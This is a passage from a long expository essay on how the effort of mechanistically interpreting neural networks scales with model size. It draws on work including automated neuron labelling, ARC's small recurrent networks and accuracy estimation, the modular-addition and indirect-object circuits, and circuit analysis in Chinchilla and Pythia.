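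The proportional rule gives the same forecast for all three shapes, but the 48-layer model has four times as many neurons as the 3-layer model and 23.5 times as many pairs of heads. With this number of layer parameters, a model with L layers has 864 × (L − 1) pairs.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, trained three families of models, varying the depth within each family but keeping the parameter count the same. In the families with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, the models that predicted text best had 5, 12 and 24 layers respectively. Models with a single layer did much worse, but the benefit of adding layers shrank quickly. Larger models also performed well across a wider range of shapes. Developers could therefore change a model's shape, and with it the number of parts, considerably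 without much effect on performance.

When a developer adds layers without adding parameters, the effect on the number of neurons depends on what the developer shrinks. Petty and colleagues kept the width and the number of attention heads per layer the same and put fewer neurons in each MLP. If GPT-2 small had 24 layers and the same total number of parameters in them, this method would leave 768 neurons per layer. The model would have 18,432 neurons in all, half as many as the real one, but the number of pairs of heads would rise from 9,504 to 39,744. The deeper model would therefore seem to take less work to reverse engineer by neuron count, but about four times as much by the count of pairs of heads.

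These counts do not measure how hard each part is to explain. In the table, a neuron in the 3-layer model has 3,072 input and output weights, while a neuron in the 48-layer model has 768. If the effort to explain a neuron grew in proportion to its weights, the wide model's smaller number of neurons would save no work, and the proportional rule would hold again. The exponent of ½ for widening holds only if a neuron in a wide model is no harder to explain than one in a narrow model.

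### Are neurons harder to explain in larger models?

The first large test of automated neuron labelling used GPT-2 XL. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, describing what the texts that strongly activated the neuron had in common. Another copy of GPT-4, given only the explanation, then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect prediction scored 1.

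OpenAI reported in an announcement with the same title that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 also gave worse explanations than humans did. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the explained model grew. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models might be the cause.

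If neurons in larger models are harder to describe, the neuron count understates how fast the work grows. But the correlation can't be converted into hours of work, because a low score may mean that the neuron needs a longer description, that GPT-4 missed a simple one, or that a single neuron is the wrong unit to explain. The OpenAI researchers also searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, and found directions with an average score of 0.718. This shows that some of the difficulty came from using neurons as the units. It doesn't show that the whole layer is easy to explain, because the search selected for high scores.

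Even a high score is weak evidence that a label is right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that each label covered and looked for other texts that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a Wednesday but not a Thursday, and also responded in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

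The original scoring method can miss errors like these. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The method scores a label on a handful of texts, some that strongly activate the neuron and some chosen at random. Random texts rarely contain "2001", so the wrong label can get a perfect score. The researchers also changed neurons' activations to see whether the model's answers changed as the labels predicted, and found no evidence of this.

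An explanation of a neuron also has to cover its effects on later parts of the model, which the 2023 labels didn't describe. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either case.

Experiments with vision models led to a different conclusion about scale. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understood single units in nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. The largest had about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, close to the ratio between GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 small. The models also differed in width, depth and training data.

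Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units. When the examples were real photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Model size had little or no effect on accuracy. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the smallest model tested.

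If this result held for language models and for effort as well as accuracy, the work would grow in proportion to the number of units, and widening a model would add less work than the increase in parameter count implies. But the experiment measured only a modest kind of understanding. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two models using less extreme test images, accuracy dropped sharply. People could recognise a unit's strongest responses without understanding its ordinary behaviour. A full explanation could still be harder in a larger model, even if scores on this task were equal.

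### What automated labelling can do now

More recent methods allow for neurons that respond to several things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a framework that can assign several concepts to one neuron or feature. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to describe and refine a neuron's concepts, and applies this method to models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

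*DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into subunits that respond to narrower kinds of text. For example, it split three neurons in a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. The neurons had label scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, respectively, but even the one that scored 0.93 responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

If the three examples were typical, GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons would become about 800,000 parts. That would raise E0, the work needed for GPT-2 small, but would change the exponent only if the number of subunits per neuron changed with model size. Many subunits may also belong together. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 labels, proposed in 2026 that much of neurons' apparent polysemanticity comes from generalising across related patterns. If so, one description might cover several subunits.

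*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) discusses work on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire found that concise descriptions of its neurons could predict strong activations. This improves on the 2023 results, though the vision experiment shows why success on strong activations may not carry over to weaker ones.

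AI systems can now also do some of the grouping that follows labelling. Researchers who trace how a model produced one output have to sort the parts involved into groups with similar roles, which can take one to two hours by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to GPT-5 mini. Its groups did as well as human-made ones on automated tests and cost 3 to 6 cents for about 80 parts. Most of the experiments used features from a trained replacement for the MLPs, but some used raw neurons. On arithmetic, GPT-5 mini's labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

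Automation makes labels cheap, but people still have to check them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) estimates that paying crowd workers to assess one explanation of one neuron costs about $2.20. At that rate, checking every neuron once would cost about $81,000 for GPT-2 small and $676,000 for GPT-2 XL. The estimate is for neurons that respond to images, so text could cost more or less. If the price per neuron stays the same, the cost of checking grows 8.3 times between the two models, compared with 12.5 times for the parameter count.

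### How many interactions matter

The number of possible pairs is a useful forecast of the work only if a reasonable share of them do something. For individual behaviours, that share may be tiny. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports circuits of ordinary neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that were as small and as faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

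Shilov and colleagues looked for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran ten million texts through the same family of model, recorded which neurons most affected each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered together. One group of six neurons, one in each of six layers, makes the model favour words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Those layers have 86,016 neurons and about 3 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, of which the group contains 15.

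Even a small group of neurons can take many tests to understand. The researchers switched off every neuron in the six layers except a group of six and four others that matter on many texts, and the predictions barely changed. Removing any one of the six also made almost no difference, but removing all six changed the predictions a great deal. Someone who tested the six one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. To see how they worked together, the researchers tested all 64 combinations. A group of 42 neurons they found for multiplication has about 4.4 trillion combinations.

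These groups account for only part of what the model does. On new texts, the researchers found a group that explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of predictions, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They found a group that explained the contributions of at least twelve layers for 3.3% of predictions. The method examined only the last token of each text and could have missed other groups, so the remaining predictions could depend on few interactions or very many.

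## Two small networks, one explained and one not

Researchers have tried to fully explain some networks much smaller than GPT-2 small. They have described the algorithm of one well-studied network with about 227,000 parameters, while another with 432 parameters remains unexplained. Under the proportional rule, the larger network should be harder to explain.

The smaller network comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. In January 2026 it published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the post that introduced the collection, the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next one they put substantial effort into has 432 parameters, but they failed to understand it as fully.

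### Finding the second-largest number

ARC spent the most time studying networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 4, 9, 1, 7, the right answer is the fourth position.

These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time. The network's hidden state consists of one value for each neuron. At each step, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the old hidden state and the new number, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The weights are the same at every step. After the last number, a matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

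A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d weights from the input to the neurons, d² weights among the neurons and n × d weights from the neurons to the scores.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | No |

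### ARC's test of full understanding

Under ARC's unusual definition, explaining why a network does well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. Running the network on a thousand lists and counting the right answers doesn't qualify, because that assumes the untested lists are like the tested ones.

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, a researcher who has looked at nothing else might estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC judges estimates in two ways. The more practical one is to check whether the estimate or random sampling with the same compute gets closer to the true accuracy. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the comparison over many versions of the network, made for example by adding noise to the weights.

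The stricter method is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking a fact about the weights that had even odds of being true adds one bit. Finding that two quantities match to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2 to the power 11. Any accuracy that the explanation fails to predict adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. That number is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the number of bits the weights take up.

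### The networks with 10 and 32 parameters

When the list has only two numbers, x0 and x1, the second-largest is the smaller one. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, and as long as none of them switches, the network's decision follows a linear rule that compares a0 × x0 with a1 × x1, where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are on. The possible inputs divide into six regions, each with a rule.

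In four of the regions, any difference between a0 and a1 favors the correct answer, so the network is always right. In the other two, the answer is reliable only if a0 and a1 are nearly equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network makes mistakes only when x0 and x1 are so close that this difference decides the answer. ARC calculated that this happens for about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate.

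The researchers then counted the surprise in bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, added 14 bits. Comparing a0 with a1 in the four easy regions added 4 bits, and the two near-matches added 11 bits each, for a total of about 40. Training plausibly needed about that much optimisation to make a0 and a1 so nearly equal, so ARC was fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The estimate took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

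The analysis also let the researchers write a perfect set of weights by hand. One neuron ends up holding x1 − x0 if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for x0 − x1. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which always equals x1 − x0, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. If x1 is larger, the first position correctly wins.

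With three numbers and four neurons, ARC no longer considered checking every region good enough. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate roughly matched sampling at equal compute, and they thought they more or less fully understood the network, though they were less sure. They could again build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

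### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for features instead. They found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other fourteen. Neuron 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or zero if they were all negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum.

Neurons 6 and 7 depend almost entirely on that pair, and neuron 1 depends on those four. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. A maximum with one number left out is useful for this task. In the list 4, 9, 1, 7, leaving out any number except the 9 still gives a maximum of 9, while leaving out the 9 gives 7. So if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number is the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

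ARC generalised the idea and built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima. It is 99% accurate but uses 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. The researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. Most of the trained network's other eleven neurons also have strong connections to many neurons at once, so there was no small isolated group to study next. Every description so far is approximate. The errors grow as the neurons get more complicated, and the researchers had no account of how they affect the final answer.

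By ARC's standard, knowing what five neurons compute doesn't explain the network, because nobody has used that knowledge to make a good estimate of the 95.3%.

### Why checking every case stops working

The method that worked for ten parameters fails here because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a network with 16 neurons and 10 steps, each neuron can be on or off at each step, which allows up to 2 to the power 160 combinations, or about 10 to the power 48. Most of these can never occur, but the number of possible ones still grows exponentially, and each may have its own linear rule.

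At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up 13,824 bits. If checking each region added just one bit of surprise, an explanation that went through more than 13,824 regions would contain more surprise than the network has bits, and so would fail ARC's test. It would also take far more compute than sampling.

This growth has little to do with parameter count. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, so a version of the 16-neuron network that took 20 numbers instead of 10 would need only 160 more parameters, all in the final matrix. This would raise the total by 37%, from 432 to 592, but square the maximum number of on-off combinations.

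### Attempts since January 2026

ARC ended its post with a challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as random sampling does with the same compute. It said success on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

One of the readers who took up the challenge in the comments under ARC's post found a simple formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The commenter wrote that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because ten neurons had not yet been examined and the account of how the weights produce the pattern was only partial.

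Martin Keane analyzed the network further in several comments. When he set every number in the list to zero except the largest two, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes come from the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy. Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the final matrix converts the angle it has reached into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size separates lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists in which it comes after.

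Another participant asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. He worked out which neurons are on at each step, which reduces the network to a chain of linear operations. The chain differs for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the top two numbers can occupy. The analysis also follows only two numbers through the network, and the mistakes it would have to predict come from the other numbers. Neither commenter produced an estimate for ordinary lists, and nobody appears to have met the challenge since.

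ARC itself made progress on a different kind of network, one with random weights and no training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of such networks without running them on any input. Its algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling across a wide range of compute budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the compute.

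Those random networks have five matrices of 256 × 256 weights, or 327,680 parameters, about 760 times as many as the network that nobody can explain. Their width helps, because at a fixed depth the algorithm's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to width, though the algorithm does worse as depth increases. It works because random weights produce activations whose distribution stays close to a bell curve. Training can introduce specific departures from that curve, and the algorithm can't yet identify which ones to track. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of a network with this kind of structure. ARC's later prize contest, worth at least $100,000, also uses random networks.

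### A larger network with a known algorithm

The network with about 227,000 parameters is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues described its algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

The network has a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its embedding and unembedding matrices cover 114 tokens (the numbers 0 to 112 and an equals sign) and have 14,592 parameters each. The positional embedding covers three positions and has 384 parameters. Attention has 65,536 parameters and the MLP has 131,712, for a total of 226,816.

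Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible sums. It first memorised those sums and only much later began to get the others right. Researchers call this grokking.

The algorithm turns numbers into angles. The network represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and the wrap-around takes care of itself because a full turn returns to the start. The attention heads and MLP combine the sines and cosines of the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

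cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The score for each candidate answer c is then roughly a weighted sum, over several frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each of these terms reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network used five frequencies, so a wrong answer that scored high at one frequency scored lower at others.

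This formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies from the network's calculations ruined its performance, while removing the rest did no harm. They concluded that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, and their description of it fits on a page.

### From a description to a proof

A formula that fits 95% of the variation could still miss something. Researchers have since tried to turn such descriptions into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value.

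A computer can prove how accurate the modular-addition network is by trying all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. This proof requires no understanding of the network, and it becomes impossibly long for networks with far more possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others looked for shorter proofs. Understanding how a network works should let a computer skip most of the cases and still guarantee high accuracy. ARC supported the work and described its own aim, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), as a similar verification that uses a mathematical kind of explanation.

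Gross and colleagues worked with small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave a stronger guarantee. The main obstacle was the small, patternless deviations that a description of the network leaves out. A proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction, so the guarantee weakens as they add up. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) attempted an estimate, which doesn't need a guarantee, for the same kind of network.

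Two later papers examined networks closer to the one that Nanda and colleagues studied. In *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied the MLP, the part that is hardest to compress, in networks that use a variant of the Fourier algorithm. They found that the neurons jointly approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This let them aim for a bound that a computer can check in time proportional to the number of parameters.

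Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition. They mostly trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation let them prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of those networks, with proofs that were faster to check than trying every input. Using only the explanations from earlier papers, they couldn't prove any useful bound on accuracy.

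### How much of the gap is real

The larger network has 525 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but the two groups meant different things by "explained". Nanda and colleagues looked for an algorithm that matched the network's scores and held up in experiments on the network's parts. ARC wants a number, derived from the weights, that is accurate enough for the computation it takes. By ARC's standard, the description of the modular-addition network would probably have been incomplete in 2023. ARC cites earlier work on modular addition and group operations as aimed at full understanding, but thinks the field is not close to fully understanding ARC's own small networks in this sense.

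The tasks also differ in a way that favours the larger network. Researchers can check it on all 12,769 sums, but they can't check the smaller network on every list of ten real numbers, because there are infinitely many.

Whether a network counts as explained also depends on the definition used. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automatically converted trained recurrent networks into Python code, and succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. By that standard, the goal is a correct program. A few lines of code can find the second-largest number, and ARC has hand-built a network that does it with 99% accuracy, but neither explains how the trained network works or why it is wrong 4.7% of the time.

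Part of the gap remains even if the 432-parameter network is held only to the standard that Nanda and colleagues applied to theirs. Nobody has published a short formula that covers all sixteen neurons and reproduces the scores on ordinary lists, although ARC's researchers and at least two others have worked on it. Keane's spiral may be the beginning of one.

The modular-addition network was probably easier to explain because it repeats itself. It has about 18 parameters for every sum it could be given, and it uses them to do the same calculation at five frequencies. Most of its 512 neurons work mainly at one frequency each, so a single description covers many of them. The 432-parameter network has much less room for repetition. Most of its neurons mix signals from many others, and removing almost any of them seriously harms its performance. A network's small size may be part of what makes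 it hard to explain, because each weight has to serve several purposes.

If so, ARC's networks may be a harsher test than a language model doing the same task. ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That doesn't quite follow, because a language model might find the second-largest number with spare neurons and a more orderly method, and a researcher could understand that method without explaining the 432 weights. However, ARC's strict standard is closer to what a safety claim needs.

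In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director bets that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it through training, so a search like the one that trained the network could also find the explanation. The work needed to explain a model would then depend on the work needed to train it, whatever its parameter count. The director puts the odds of being right at less than 50-50.

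## One behaviour traced in GPT-2 small and in Chinchilla

Researchers can't yet compare the work of explaining two whole language models, but they have traced single behaviours in models of very different sizes. In GPT-2 small, they traced how the model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used similar methods to study how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 565 times as many as GPT-2 small.

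### Choosing a name in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

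This measure is based only on the two names and leaves out every other word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has 79.7% accuracy on the task, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the correct name is the model's top choice.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced the contribution of one attention head at a time with what that head produced on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name fell sharply, the head mattered. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced these heads, using a version of the test that changes only the path between two chosen parts of the model.

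They identified 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. At the second "John", duplicate token heads record where the first "John" was. Induction heads provide the same information by another route, with help from previous token heads. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers three name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

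The remaining two classes were unexpected. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name, perhaps because this reduces the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. Eight backup name mover heads copy the name only if the regular ones stop working. When the researchers disabled all three regular name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. A workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* listed 28 heads in the seven classes, so the size of this circuit depends on the analysis.

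### Three tests of the explanation

The researchers tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

Completeness means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If it does, disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should do about the same damage to both. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to try. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst subsets found a difference as large as 87% of the original preference. (It is a coincidence that this matches the faithfulness score.)

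Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. The researchers showed that each head changed the preference by at least 1% of its original size once they had disabled a suitable set of other heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. This circuit was about as faithful as the full one, so a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes all the relevant heads. The simpler circuit matched the model less well when random subsets of heads were disabled, but a search for the worst subsets found similarly large mismatches for both circuits.

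The researchers left the unexplained MLPs running during their tests. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. The researchers also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads draw on the second "John".

Variengien, one of the co-authors, later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which scrambles whatever an explanation implies is irrelevant. About half of the preference for the right name survived when the MLPs could still pass information along, with large variation between sentences. When he allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, 22% survived.

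The explanation did help the researchers find sentences that confuse the model. If the circuit discards the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the wrong name scored higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. But the right name still scored higher in about three quarters of cases. A forum post, *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t*, points out that the published procedure doesn't specify an answer when both names appear twice, so something outside it must be helping the model choose the right name.

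The paper has five authors, all from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and one also from UC Berkeley. They don't report how many months the work took, but they say they left out some checks for lack of time. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

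Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, a behaviour that smaller models in the same family don't have. They used MMLU, a test of about 16,000 questions on subjects from biology to accounting, each answered with A, B, C or D. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 68%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, although it did a little better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters.

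The study examined only how the model outputs the letter of the right answer once it has identified that answer. It did not examine how the model identifies the answer, which probably involves far more of the network.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Because each part adds its output to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate every part's direct contribution to the correct letter without running the model again for each one. They did this for 128 questions on six topics that Chinchilla was good at. A few parts contributed moderately and a great many contributed slightly. The 45 largest contributors, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution.

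To check that these parts mattered, the researchers ran the model on one question and replaced the activations of all 45 parts with those from another question that had its own right answer. The model mostly switched to the other question's answer, recovering most of its usual accuracy. But the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects than expected when the researchers swapped their activations one at a time, and the paper has no satisfying explanation for this.

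The 32 heads fell into four rough groups. Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels, single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label, and amplification heads seem to strengthen information already there. Most of the 13 MLPs favoured one or two particular letters. The researchers also found earlier heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, but they had not confirmed every step in this process.

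### How the account weakened when the labels changed

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out what information the correct letter heads use. A head computes one list of numbers, called a query, from the current token and another, called a key, from each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more the head draws on that earlier token. They could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions encode a label's place in a list, such as "second item".

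If so, the heads should work the same way whatever the labels are. Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by prediction error. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

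So the heads rely partly on position in a list and partly on something specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers wrote the heads' procedure as a few lines of code, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right. The code would not reliably predict what the heads do with a mixed set of labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* has seven authors. Lieberum led the project and did most of the experiments, Rahtz joined the analysis later, and János Kramár extensively redesigned the code to work on large models. The paper calls finding and classifying circuits by hand "very labor intensive" but doesn't give the hours or months it took. The forum post announcing the paper says that nothing fundamental broke at this scale, "though it was a massive infra pain". Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique in AI Frontiers describes a "months-long effort", without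 a figure or a source.

### Comparing the two studies

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 70 billion |
| Heads in the model | 144 | 5,120 |
| Parts identified | 26 heads | 32 heads and 13 MLPs |
| What they cover | The whole task, apart from the MLPs | Mainly the last step |
| Authors | 5 | 7 |
| Time spent | Not recorded | "Months", second-hand |

The number of heads identified grew only from 26 to 32, but the GPT-2 small circuit runs from the names to the answer, while the 32 heads in Chinchilla mostly do the final step. Three name movers normally do that step in GPT-2 small. Going from three heads to 32 while the parameter count increases 565-fold gives a scaling exponent of about 0.37. Part of the increase comes from different cutoffs, because Wang and colleagues picked the heads with the largest effects, whereas Lieberum and colleagues kept adding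 parts until they reached 80%.

The tasks are different too, and the larger model's circuit is less well understood. If the Chinchilla team had traced every earlier step and explained how the heads respond to other labels, the work might have been several times greater. The two studies show that the work of finding a circuit's main parts need not grow anywhere near 565-fold, but they don't show how the work of completing the explanation grows.

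### The same tasks at several sizes

A fairer comparison would keep the task the same. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found that a small set of heads directly affected the choice of name. Some of these heads didn't attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism than in GPT-2 small.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. They found circuits for four tasks, including the choice between two names and the "greater-than" task, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used an automated method to search each model for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

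Every model that could do the name task used name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared. The 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate token heads, but larger ones did. Copy suppression heads worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mainly lowered the score of the wrong name. The researchers warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of methods.

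Circuits also tended to be bigger in bigger models. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.72 for the name task, 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for matching verbs to subjects and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. These correlations don't measure how fast circuits grow, so they don't give a scaling exponent. According to Tigges and colleagues, larger models use more heads for the same role instead of giving each head a more specialised one. If so, one description could cover many heads, and the work of describing a circuit would grow more slowly than the circuit.

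The compute for finding a circuit grows faster than that. Tigges and colleagues' method needs a fixed number of runs whatever the model's size, but each run takes more compute in a larger model, roughly in proportion to parameter count. More accurate methods also need more runs as models grow. Tigges and colleagues left the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute. The experiments took two months on a machine with eight graphics processors, though that covered many stages of each model's training.

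More recent circuit studies of larger models have mostly used smaller units than whole heads and MLPs. For example, the 2026 work on Llama 3.1 8B found small, faithful circuits of individual neurons. Anthropic's circuit tracing works on frontier models, but *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says it gives up some rigour to do so. The same post reports that circuits in specially trained sparse models are often simple enough to understand fully in a day. None of these studies appears to have recorded how many hours it took to explain the same behaviour at two model sizes.

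### From one behaviour to the whole model

Parameter count probably overstates how much harder it is to explain a single simple behaviour in a larger model. But larger models also have more behaviours to explain. For example, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model never learned the name task, and the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla couldn't choose the right letter.

Suppose each behaviour takes the same work in a model of any size. If the number of behaviours doubled with each tenfold increase in parameter count, work would grow as the parameter count to the power 0.3, and Chinchilla would take about 7 times as much work as GPT-2 small. If the number of behaviours grew in proportion to parameter count, Chinchilla would take 565 times as much, as the proportional rule predicts.

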